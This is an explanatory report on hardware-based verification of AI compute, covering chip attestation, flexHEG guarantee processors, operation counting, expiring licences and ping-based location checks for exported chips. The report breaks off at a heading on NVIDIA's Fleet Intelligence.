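# Security risks of privileged access in hardware-based AI verification

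## What is to be verified, and what access that takes

Hardware-based AI verification uses computer chips, or equipment attached to them, to check claims about how organisations train and run AI systems. A government could use it to find out whether exported chips have stayed where the buyer said they would, and two rival states could use it to confirm that each is keeping an agreement on AI development. Most proposals give someone privileged access, meaning a channel through which they can read, measure, sign for, update or disable a chip from beneath the owner's software, at a level the owner does not control. Anyone who steals or abuses that channel gets the same abilities.

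Chips attract this attention because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to police, whereas a large training run needs buildings full of specialised processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that such runs draw conspicuous amounts of power, that governments can restrict who buys the chips, and that the operations can be counted. Chip production also depends on a few firms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to TSMC for fabrication, NVIDIA for design and ASML for manufacturing equipment. The paper uses "hardware-enabled mechanism" to mean any function, in or attached to an AI chip, that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. Some of these mechanisms would need new chips, while others would need only a software update.

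The prover makes a claim about its computing, and the verifier checks it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses these terms for states, but they can also apply to a company and its regulator. The design depends heavily on how much the two distrust each other. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is just as capable and wants to steal the prover's secrets. Satellite photographs and espionage need no cooperation from the prover, but they reveal little about what a computer is calculating. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort.

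### The claims

The simplest claim is that a particular chip, identified by its serial number, is in the country where the buyer said it would be. Export controls on AI chips depend on such claims, but officials currently have no reliable way to check them after a sale.

Next comes the amount of compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running it on text cut into short pieces called tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training software works out the correction. That gives a rule of thumb:

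training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and attaches further duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. But both inputs to the formula come from the developer. According to Ansari, the European, American and British approaches have all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

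A verifier could also estimate this number from the hardware. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 10.5 million hours to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed during training. A verifier who knew how many chips a developer had, and how long they ran, could calculate the maximum compute used without seeing the model. That maximum would not show whether the operations went into one large model or a thousand small ones.

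A verifier may also ask what kind of workload the chips ran: training, inference (running a finished model for its users), or something unrelated to AI. In the scheme of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the prover declares the workload type each time it loads a workload, along with where in memory the model and data will be stored. System software then compares the declaration with the code and the running data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the cruder option of making large-scale training impossible on some chips. Operators would group the chips into small pods with external connections too slow for the constant exchange of corrections that training across many pods normally requires.

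Verifying claims about the training procedure requires even more detail. A regulator might want to know that a developer left out a prohibited dataset, or that a particular safety test was run and gave a certain result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that, once the model is in use, the claim might be that automated oversight accompanies it. Cankaya argues that totals, such as training compute or the share of chips doing inference, are too coarse to catch covert development, and that a verification system should therefore capture evidence that identifies each workload. If that is right, the verifier's instruments have to handle far more of the prover's confidential material.

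The hardest claim to support is that no undeclared run took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a method called compute accounting, in which the developer produces a verifiable receipt for every workload in its data centres, shows that none of them contributed to a forbidden run, and shows that the receipts add up to the centres' full capacity. Small gaps in the total matter. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers a data centre of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, whose operator hides 1 per cent of the work. At 10^17 operations per second, the hidden work would reach 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With 100,000 chips, the same 1 per cent would pass the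 EU's threshold of 10^25 in the same time. The estimate is rough and assumes the chips run at full speed, but it indicates how complete the accounts would have to be.

### How a chip vouches for itself

The owner of a machine controls what its ordinary software reports, so a verifier needs evidence the owner cannot easily rewrite. The usual evidence is an attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it has loaded.

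Hardware-based verification relies on the order in which a computer starts. Code in permanent memory on the chip runs first and hands over to the firmware, the low-level software that sets up the hardware. The firmware loads the operating system, and applications come last. Each layer can restrict the layers above it or give them false information, so controlling the firmware gives more power than controlling an application. At the bottom is the root of trust, the key and code on which all later security checks depend. No lower layer exists to check it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *roots of trust* includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted."

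Many attestation schemes support a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. One common type encrypts everything the processor sends to memory, so the operator's software handles only encrypted data. This design was meant for cloud customers who distrust their host's software. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), recent TEEs have favoured low overhead over resistance to physical attack.

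Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an early-access document from the manufacturer, describes how attestation works on one widely used AI chip. With the measuring step filled in from Gloria Z's general account, the sequence runs as follows:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private identity key, unique to the chip, into fuses on the silicon. It keeps the matching public key and, by its own account, destroys all other copies of the private one.
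2. When the chip powers on, the root of trust checks that the firmware carries NVIDIA's signature, and the chip runs no firmware without it.
3. As software loads, the hardware computes a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and adds it to a running record. This is the measured start-up.
4. The chip derives an attestation key at each full reset, and the identity key signs a certificate for it.
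5. The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts that number and its measurements into a report and signs the report with the attestation key. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the owner cannot replay one.
6. The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key to the identity key and up to NVIDIA's root certificate, makes sure that NVIDIA has revoked none of them, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

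Every step depends on the manufacturer. NVIDIA creates the identity keys and signs the firmware, and Nertney presents NVIDIA's online service as the primary way to validate the reports, with a local option for disconnected sites. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company also endorses its networking chips and supplies the reference measurements that a verifier uses to check them. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new key, could in principle sign a valid-looking report about any software without having the chip.

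A genuine attestation report identifies the software that a machine loaded, but someone still has to examine that software and decide whether it does what the rules require. The report also doesn't account for the whole machine. Operators commonly divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Gloria Z points out that one virtual machine can return a perfect report while the operator starts another beside it that runs a different model and no monitoring. A verifier who wants to rule out undeclared runs needs either more than attestation or attestation that covers everything on the chip.

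### Five levels of access

The proposals differ in how far into the machine the verifier reaches.

| Level of access | What the verifier can see | What the verifier can change |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Power draw, heat, traffic on the cables between machines | Nothing on the chip |
| A software agent on the host | Whatever the operating system exposes, such as chip utilisation and memory traffic | Whatever the agent's permissions allow on that server |
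| Signed reports from the chip | The chip's identity, its firmware version and hashes of the software it loaded | Nothing through the report; whoever signs the firmware can change what the chip measures |
| A processor on the chip's data path | Instructions and data entering and leaving the chip | Potentially the traffic itself, which the processor is in a position to alter, delay or refuse |
| The power to block or disable | Possibly no more than a count of operations | Whether the chip runs, and how fast |

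"Outside" here means outside the chip, though not always outside the building. Electricity meters are at this level, and so are network taps, passive devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic between machines. A meter reveals much less than a tap. Ansari notes that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A tap captures the data that the machines exchange, so Cankaya's design sends the verifier only commitments (short values that fix the data without revealing it) and leaves the data with the prover.

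A software agent can observe the workload more directly. Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power, network traffic and chip utilisation have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Those tests were done in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the workload. An owner who controls the operating system can also feed the agent false readings, which is the main reason to move the measurement into the chip.

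Privileged access in the strict sense begins with signed reports, because the owner cannot read the signing key or replace the firmware that takes the measurements. At this level, the verifier can only gather information. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) states that software backed by a trusted execution environment could verify how someone used the hardware but could not prevent a use that broke the rules.

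The guarantee processor is a proposed second processor that would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and check or enforce rules. One of its purposes is prevention. It would count operations as they happened and would not have to rely on data reported by the AI chip. Ansari observes that the published designs do not yet specify how much routing all of the chip's traffic through this processor would slow the chip.

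Blocking can also work without any view of the workload. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes offline licensing, in which a chip uses up its licence as it performs operations and then slows down or stops. In one version that Ansari cites, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1 per cent of its performance. If someone other than the owner can trigger the shutdown remotely, the mechanism is a kill switch. The five levels are therefore not a simple scale of intrusiveness. A licensing scheme may be able to stop a data centre while revealing almost nothing about the prover's models, and a data-path processor with no authority to block anything might handle every secret the prover has. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else,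 hope to avoid much of this access.

### Disclosed access and hidden backdoors

Critics often call privileged access a backdoor, but the word has no settled meaning. The NIST glossary mostly uses it for an "undocumented" way into a computer system, which would exclude a licensing function described in the product manual. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reprints two official definitions. One describes a mechanism that is typically hidden and unauthorised, while the other covers any intentionally designed vulnerability that enables access and doesn't mention secrecy. CNAS maintains that good designs need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and contrasts them with the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with what CNAS calls a built-in back door. The US government had publicly announced Clipper's access feature, so it was not a backdoor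 under the narrower definition of a hidden, unauthorised mechanism.

Disclosing privileged access lets a chip's owner know it exists and lets outsiders examine it, but the parties dispute whether disclosure makes the chip more secure. Most data-centre servers already have one documented form of such access, a small management controller with its own network connection, through which technicians can see the screen, replace firmware and cut the power. Nertney warns that this access could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's H100 limits the controller's access by closing its paths to customer data and leaving only basic information about the card's health.

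## The case for verification built into the chip

States that fear each other's AI programmes could, in principle, appoint a neutral inspector to go through each side's records and announce whether it had kept the rules, without revealing how its models worked. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a paper commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple argue that rival powers would find it extremely hard to agree on an inspector. The two sides could instead open their records to each other, but that could compromise national security and speed up the race by passing on technology. The paper proposes giving the inspector's role to hardware attached to the AI chip. It calls this design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, "flexible" because authorised parties could change the checks after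 the chip is sold.

The premise of flexHEG proposals is that a verifier can learn whether a detailed claim is true without seeing the details. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The developer won't hand over the model, and the regulator won't hand over the test because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to fail them on purpose. A flexHEG device could hold both, run the test and release only the score. Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype of this kind of evaluation that runs on current chips, using their confidential-computing features.

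The paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, adds a commercial argument. If regulators could confirm where chips were and what they did, they would have less reason to extend export controls to more countries, and manufacturers could keep selling to those countries. The paper concedes that rolling back existing controls might require extremely high confidence. It also argues that the rules could have almost no effect on ordinary computing, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023.

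Built-in verification only works for claims with a precise technical definition. A device can count operations, but nobody has a definition of a "safe" model that it could apply. It also couldn't determine whether someone searching for software vulnerabilities meant to fix or exploit them. Where automatic checking fails, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the verifier's representative study the detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. This brings back a human inspector and much of the distrust the design is meant to avoid.

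### The parts of a flexHEG device

The design in Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* centres on a guarantee processor, which signs the results of its checks and can be far smaller than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of Blackwell's 192 computing units. It could then recalculate a random sample of the chip's results and compare them with the originals. A small processor is also easier to audit, and its designers could publish the plans without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

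How far a verifier can trust the processor's data depends on where the processor sits. A processor plugged into a spare port would depend on readings that the chip's owner might falsify on the way. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer to put a component called an interlock on the only route for data and instructions into the AI chip. Because the interlock handles this traffic directly, it can treat the AI chip as a black box, and the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's manufacturer as much.

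The easiest place to add an interlock is probably the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can replace these cards, and Amazon already uses its own as a security boundary. But in NVIDIA's recent racks, 72 chips can exchange data over direct links that bypass the card. The guarantee processor could compensate by reading the chips' memory, although Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake those readings too.

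The interlock would also encrypt data leaving the device so that only approved devices could read it. The authors estimate the cost for NVIDIA's H100 by multiplying the traffic by about 75 operations per byte and dividing by the chip's capacity. For the direct links between chips, this gives:

(900 × 10^9 bytes per second × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations per second) ≈ 3 per cent

Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would take about 11 per cent. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate and covers only the encryption, not the checking.

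A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. For claims about past use, a tamper-evident enclosure, which lets an inspector tell if someone has opened it, may be enough. Promises about future use need more, because a state that has decided to break an agreement openly won't mind leaving traces. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an enclosure that reacts to tampering. One option is to embed a fine conductive mesh in the walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors detect, and a battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power.

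When the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign claims. Without that key, a stolen chip could no longer sign them. Designers could also have the device destroy the chip by discharging capacitors into it, by permanently connecting thousands of tiny electrical links that must stay disconnected for the chip to work, or (more experimentally) by igniting a reactive material on its surface.

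Sealing an AI chip is harder than sealing the small security processors that banks and governments already use. A current chip gives off as much as 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat across its wall. Chips also fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips in each enclosure so that nobody has to open it for repairs. They also think nation states can probably break today's best enclosures, and they could not estimate what each break-in would cost.

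### Counting operations across many chips

A single chip's report covers only a small part of a training run that uses thousands of chips, so the guarantee processors would combine their reports. If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, one processor can sign a statement that the result took X + Y + Z operations, and then a less specific statement that it took "less than L". The prover needs to give the verifier only the second statement.

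Adding up the reports is less simple than it sounds, because chips pass results back and forth. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B with that number attached. B performs 1,000 more and sends the result back, marked 3,000. If A now adds 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations between them. To avoid this double counting, Petrie and Aarne have each interlock keep a table with a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced its data:

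1. The operator switches each chip off and on again, which clears any stored data.
2. The chip's interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
3. As the chip works, the interlock raises that count.
4. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its whole table in front of the data.
5. The receiving interlock copies any entries that it lacks. Where both tables have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

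The total is the sum of the entries. In the example, B's table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. When the table returns to A, A already has 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a table for a million chips would fill roughly 30 megabytes. The authors consider that small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange.

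A dishonest developer could still try to launder operations by training a model almost to the limit, exporting it, restarting the chips with their counts at zero, and loading the half-trained model as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences, both using a hash of the incoming data. An auditor could inspect the data and confirm that people, not an earlier training run, had produced it. Alternatively, the device could accept only data whose hash an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

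The method also relies on each interlock having a correct count of the operations its own chip has performed. The count might come from the chip's built-in performance counters, the programs sent to the chip, or its power use. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for checking a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. A single compromised device might also do a lot of damage. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few such devices could secretly pass averaged corrections between supposedly separate clusters, letting the clusters train a single model.

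Even with perfect counts, a developer could evade the limit by training several specialist models, each below it, and joining them into one system outside the monitored chips. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model. They propose setting the limits conservatively, and perhaps requiring developers to tell a regulator what each model is for.

### The conditions the designers set

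FlexHEG gives a device access to almost everything an AI developer wants to keep secret, so Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for it, including that it have no hidden means of surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaws. Third parties must be able to confirm this themselves. The guarantee processor's design would be open, and inspectors would scan randomly chosen chips to see whether they matched it. A more cautious version would use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result, so that one corrupt supplier could not decide the outcome. Updates could require signatures from several parties.

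Petrie and colleagues also want to separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor. The sensors and the self-destruct circuit would be fully self-contained, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. Otherwise an attacker who gained control of the guarantee processor might be able to set off the self-destruct circuits in a whole data centre.

FlexHEG must also meet commercial conditions. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think it should raise costs by no more than 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulators require it, and 20 per cent if it has high-level political support. It must not noticeably slow the links between chips, and false alarms must be rare.

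In Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea, the device would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself, without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also limit future rules, so that no later update could turn the device into a surveillance tool. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this version was probably out of reach for early devices. Someone would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language, then enforce the definitions with a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could correct. They also doubted that anyone could justify so much trust in a technology before it had been widely used. Early devices would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations.

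This is a substantial retreat from the original idea. The practical version still hides the contents of a workload, but the authorities would know where the chips were, and the limits on future updates would depend on whoever could sign them. The paper suggests that the closest substitute is a device that only verifies claims, or perhaps enforces commitments its owner chose to make, and that no one can force to update.

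### Licences that expire

Some proponents want the chip to enforce rules as well as check compliance, through offline licensing. A regulator would issue each licence as a cryptographic key, and the owner would need a new licence once the chip had used up the old one. The chip would not need an internet connection, since someone could carry the licence into the building on a storage device.

A regulator can stop a chip more reliably by letting its licence expire than by sending a command to stop. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command, but cannot forge a new licence without the regulator's key. The chip therefore shuts down unless the regulator renews its licence. Petrie and colleagues call expiring licences the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

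Licensing needs the highest level of access because it has to work against an owner who wants the chip to keep running. A licence check has to control something the chip needs to operate. If the check were only software inside a trusted execution environment, the owner could run the next workload without it. The owner must also be unable to reset the counter, remove the check or replace the key that the chip accepts, which in effect gives the regulator partial control of a chip that someone else has bought.

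Petrie has published a separate design that spreads the check across the chip. As Ansari describes it, thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of essential circuitry, and a block whose allowance ran out would introduce faults that made the chip useless. Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that this is too few, because designers would have to add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay, is a commercial precedent for the basic idea, though those customers are a much milder threat than a hostile state.

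Licensing is attractive because it does not depend on catching and punishing anyone. Petrie and colleagues have in mind terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. A regulator might require a licence only for very large training runs and grant it after an audit. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a licence for any use of the chip is "effectively a remote off-switch".

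That partly conflicts with their rule that nobody should be able to trigger the tamper response remotely. Withholding a licence wouldn't destroy a chip, but it could still stop one, and anyone who took control of the licensing system might stop many. FlexHEG's update system raises the same problem. To make sure owners install new rules and security fixes, the designers suggest that the guarantee processor could block any chip that had gone, say, three months without an update.

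One way to soften this is to guarantee chips a permanent minimum of function, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a valid licence could still work in a small cluster, or run models that the authorities had approved in advance. But owners could refuse any update to the minimum, so a bug or loophole in it might never be fixed.

The designers do not consider enforcement essential. They argue that a device that only verified claims would give states no new coercive power. Their simple game-theoretic model suggests that an agreement could last if the parties detected cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75 per cent. The parties would also have to see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in uncoordinated development, and value winning less than 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. Nobody knows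 whether real governments would meet those conditions, but the model shows that the case for flexHEG need not depend on a kill switch.

### How far off the hardware is

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy assesses which of these ideas engineers could build. It covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. It rates each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale, and gives some two ratings because a simple version is closer to ready than a secure one.

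| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud providers' billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Software-based location checks, a chip registry |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Operation counting on the chip, flexHEG claims, licence-based off-switches |
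| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a working system | Training runs that start only after several parties have signed, limits on networking built into chips |

Ansari then considers how well the mechanisms suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by industry. A domestic regulator can do much of its work with billing records and identity checks on cloud customers. A treaty between rivals needs stronger evidence, and the mechanisms that could supply it are mostly the least mature. Operation counting on the chip, cryptographic proof of training, flexHEG and hardware off-switches all still need research and development.

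Ansari also places physical inspections and controls on chipmaking equipment at the core of a treaty. Both are much closer to readiness than the new hardware, so a treaty would have some tools without it. The ratings are also one author's reading of the published literature, made without a panel of experts. Ansari chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed, and classified work may be further ahead. The low rating for flexHEG is still easy to defend. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but Ansari reports that nobody has fabricated the full design or tested it against physical attack.

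The proponents' timelines depend on how much of the hardware has to change. If flexHEG fits easily into existing machines, through new firmware or an added component, Petrie and Aarne think it could be deployed in two to four years, and they sketch a research programme for this costing between $10 million and $100 million. If chipmakers have to build it in, they estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become uncompetitive for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start.

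Petrie and Aarne published these figures in April 2025 and hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Only the fastest version of the easy route would have met that date. If manufacturers had begun work on integrated hardware in April 2025, it would have replaced older chips between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

Ansari estimates a total of six to eight years or more, based on an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. Peigné-Lefebvre and others estimate that verification-grade chips are six to ten years away. The optimistic estimates mostly assume either that existing machines will accept the new parts or that manufacturers will cooperate from the start.

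After a delay, governments may be less able to require new features in AI chips. They can do so now because so few companies make the chips, but Ansari estimates that this leverage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. Eight years of work beginning in 2026 would end in 2034, between those dates.

Supporters of flexHEG propose to start with a cruder system. Petrie and colleagues describe an early version that combines the security features of existing chips with a custom network card, locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras. Companies already have a reason to buy much of this, because it would help protect their models from theft. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years. It would not stop a determined state, but tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide from inspectors.

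## The case for checking where exported chips are

FlexHEG is still a design, but software that estimates where a chip is, a much simpler form of hardware verification, is already going into commercial data centres. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and officials want to know when a chip sold to a permitted buyer ends up somewhere else.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University about the scale of chip smuggling. By one estimate, smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which gives a minimum, but researchers have to guess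 how much remains hidden. The true total is twice the known amount if half of the smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90 per cent is hidden. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), NVIDIA said in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant.

The supply chain makes diversion hard to spot. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. To detect diversion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas sites.

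Supporters of location checks don't claim that the checks would end smuggling. Feldgoise expects them to give BIS leads and make smugglers spend money on evasion, although he thinks nobody can know how many smugglers this would deter. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues, as O'Gara and colleagues do, that such checks could reduce the need for broad export bans.

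### How a ping limits a chip's distance

The leading method is ping-based location verification, which bounds a chip's distance from a known server by how fast the chip returns a signed reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald on the basic procedure, and IAPS supplies more of the detail. In outline, it works like this:

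1. The verifier sets up a "landmark" server at a known location, near the place where the chip is supposed to be.
2. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a device holding that chip's key.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.
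6. Other landmark servers can repeat the test, and the verifier combines the results.

No signal travels faster than light, and the message has to go out and back, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer has registered a chip in Singapore, and the chip returns a signed reply to a Singapore server in 8 milliseconds. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 kilometres away. A more cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because microwave links come close to it. That raises the limit to 1,200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

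The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because a circle with a radius of 800 kilometres also includes Peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. The chip is probably closer than the limit, since cables rarely run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and signing the reply takes time.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because the chip can't sign the random number before receiving it and signals can't travel faster than light. This suits export enforcement, because a smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen can't produce the 8-millisecond reply that would clear it, and can only let it answer slowly or not at all. A slow or missing reply doesn't prove smuggling, since a congested network or a broken chip can look the same, but it gives investigators somewhere to start. IAPS suggests that regulators also look for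 chips that have stopped reporting or whose delay suddenly changes.

The landmark servers have to be in the right places. If a chip answered a server in Hanoi in 8 milliseconds, it could be on either side of the Chinese border, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 320 kilometres away, a round trip of a little over 3 milliseconds in fibre. A server on another continent would not help either, because even a chip in its declared location would take so long to answer that the circle of its possible locations would cover much of the world.

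Verifiers could get tighter estimates by assuming that signals travel at typical public internet speeds, but IAPS warns that an owner could exploit this assumption with "dark fibre", private cable that avoids congestion and indirect routes. If a verifier assumed an effective speed of 100 kilometres per millisecond, a chip in Shenzhen that answered over a direct cable in 26 milliseconds would appear to be within 1,300 kilometres of Singapore, half the real distance. Calculations based on the speed of light give less precise estimates, but dark fibre cannot defeat them.

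The method also assumes that the chip's private key exists only inside that chip, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key.

A ping requires much less access than flexHEG. The chip signs a number, and the verifier learns nothing about the work the chip is doing. IAPS maintains that such a system would not permit invasive monitoring and would only let owners make claims that others could check. But in the same paper, IAPS suggests steps regulators might take when a chip fails the test, including "region locking", which would disable the chip or restrict some of its functions. The ping cannot do this by itself. Someone would have to add a kill switch, which a failed location check would then trigger.

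### Pings and the alternatives

The satellite positioning used in phones is far more precise, so it might seem a better choice for export officials. IAPS compares it with two other ways of locating a chip electronically.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment to fake the signals can cost as little as $200; signals may not reach a chip indoors |
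| Nearby phone masts or wireless networks | 50 to 500 metres in most cities | Relies on insecure networks; usually needs an added antenna |
| Signal delay | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Imprecise; needs a well-placed network of secure servers |

The least precise method is preferable because export controls mostly depend on which country a chip is in, and because the chip's owner can fake the signals that the first two methods rely on. IAPS concedes that moderately or highly capable adversaries could still manipulate delay measurements, but it thinks a central registry of chips would make large-scale cheating harder.

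CSET's broader comparison, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, covered five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management tools and electronic location. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their assessment, only physical inspections and electronic location met all four conditions. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that qualifies.

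The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result strongly favors pings, but it comes from a model, and adding scenarios cannot correct an assumption that all of them share. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations. CSET concludes that a ping system backed by a small number of physical inspections would probably be most effective.

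IAPS estimates that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that would be under $10 each. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report about a shipment of 17,544 NVIDIA GB300 processors worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. Even if IAPS's estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the cost would be trivial compared with the price of the chips. Investigating chips that fail the test would cost extra.

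Inspections are still useful because, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has installed them. A smuggler might well divert them at that stage. The ping system would then register only that some chips had never come online, and someone would have to go and look for them. IAPS suggests using pings first, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and an owner could use AI to generate a false feed.

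### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

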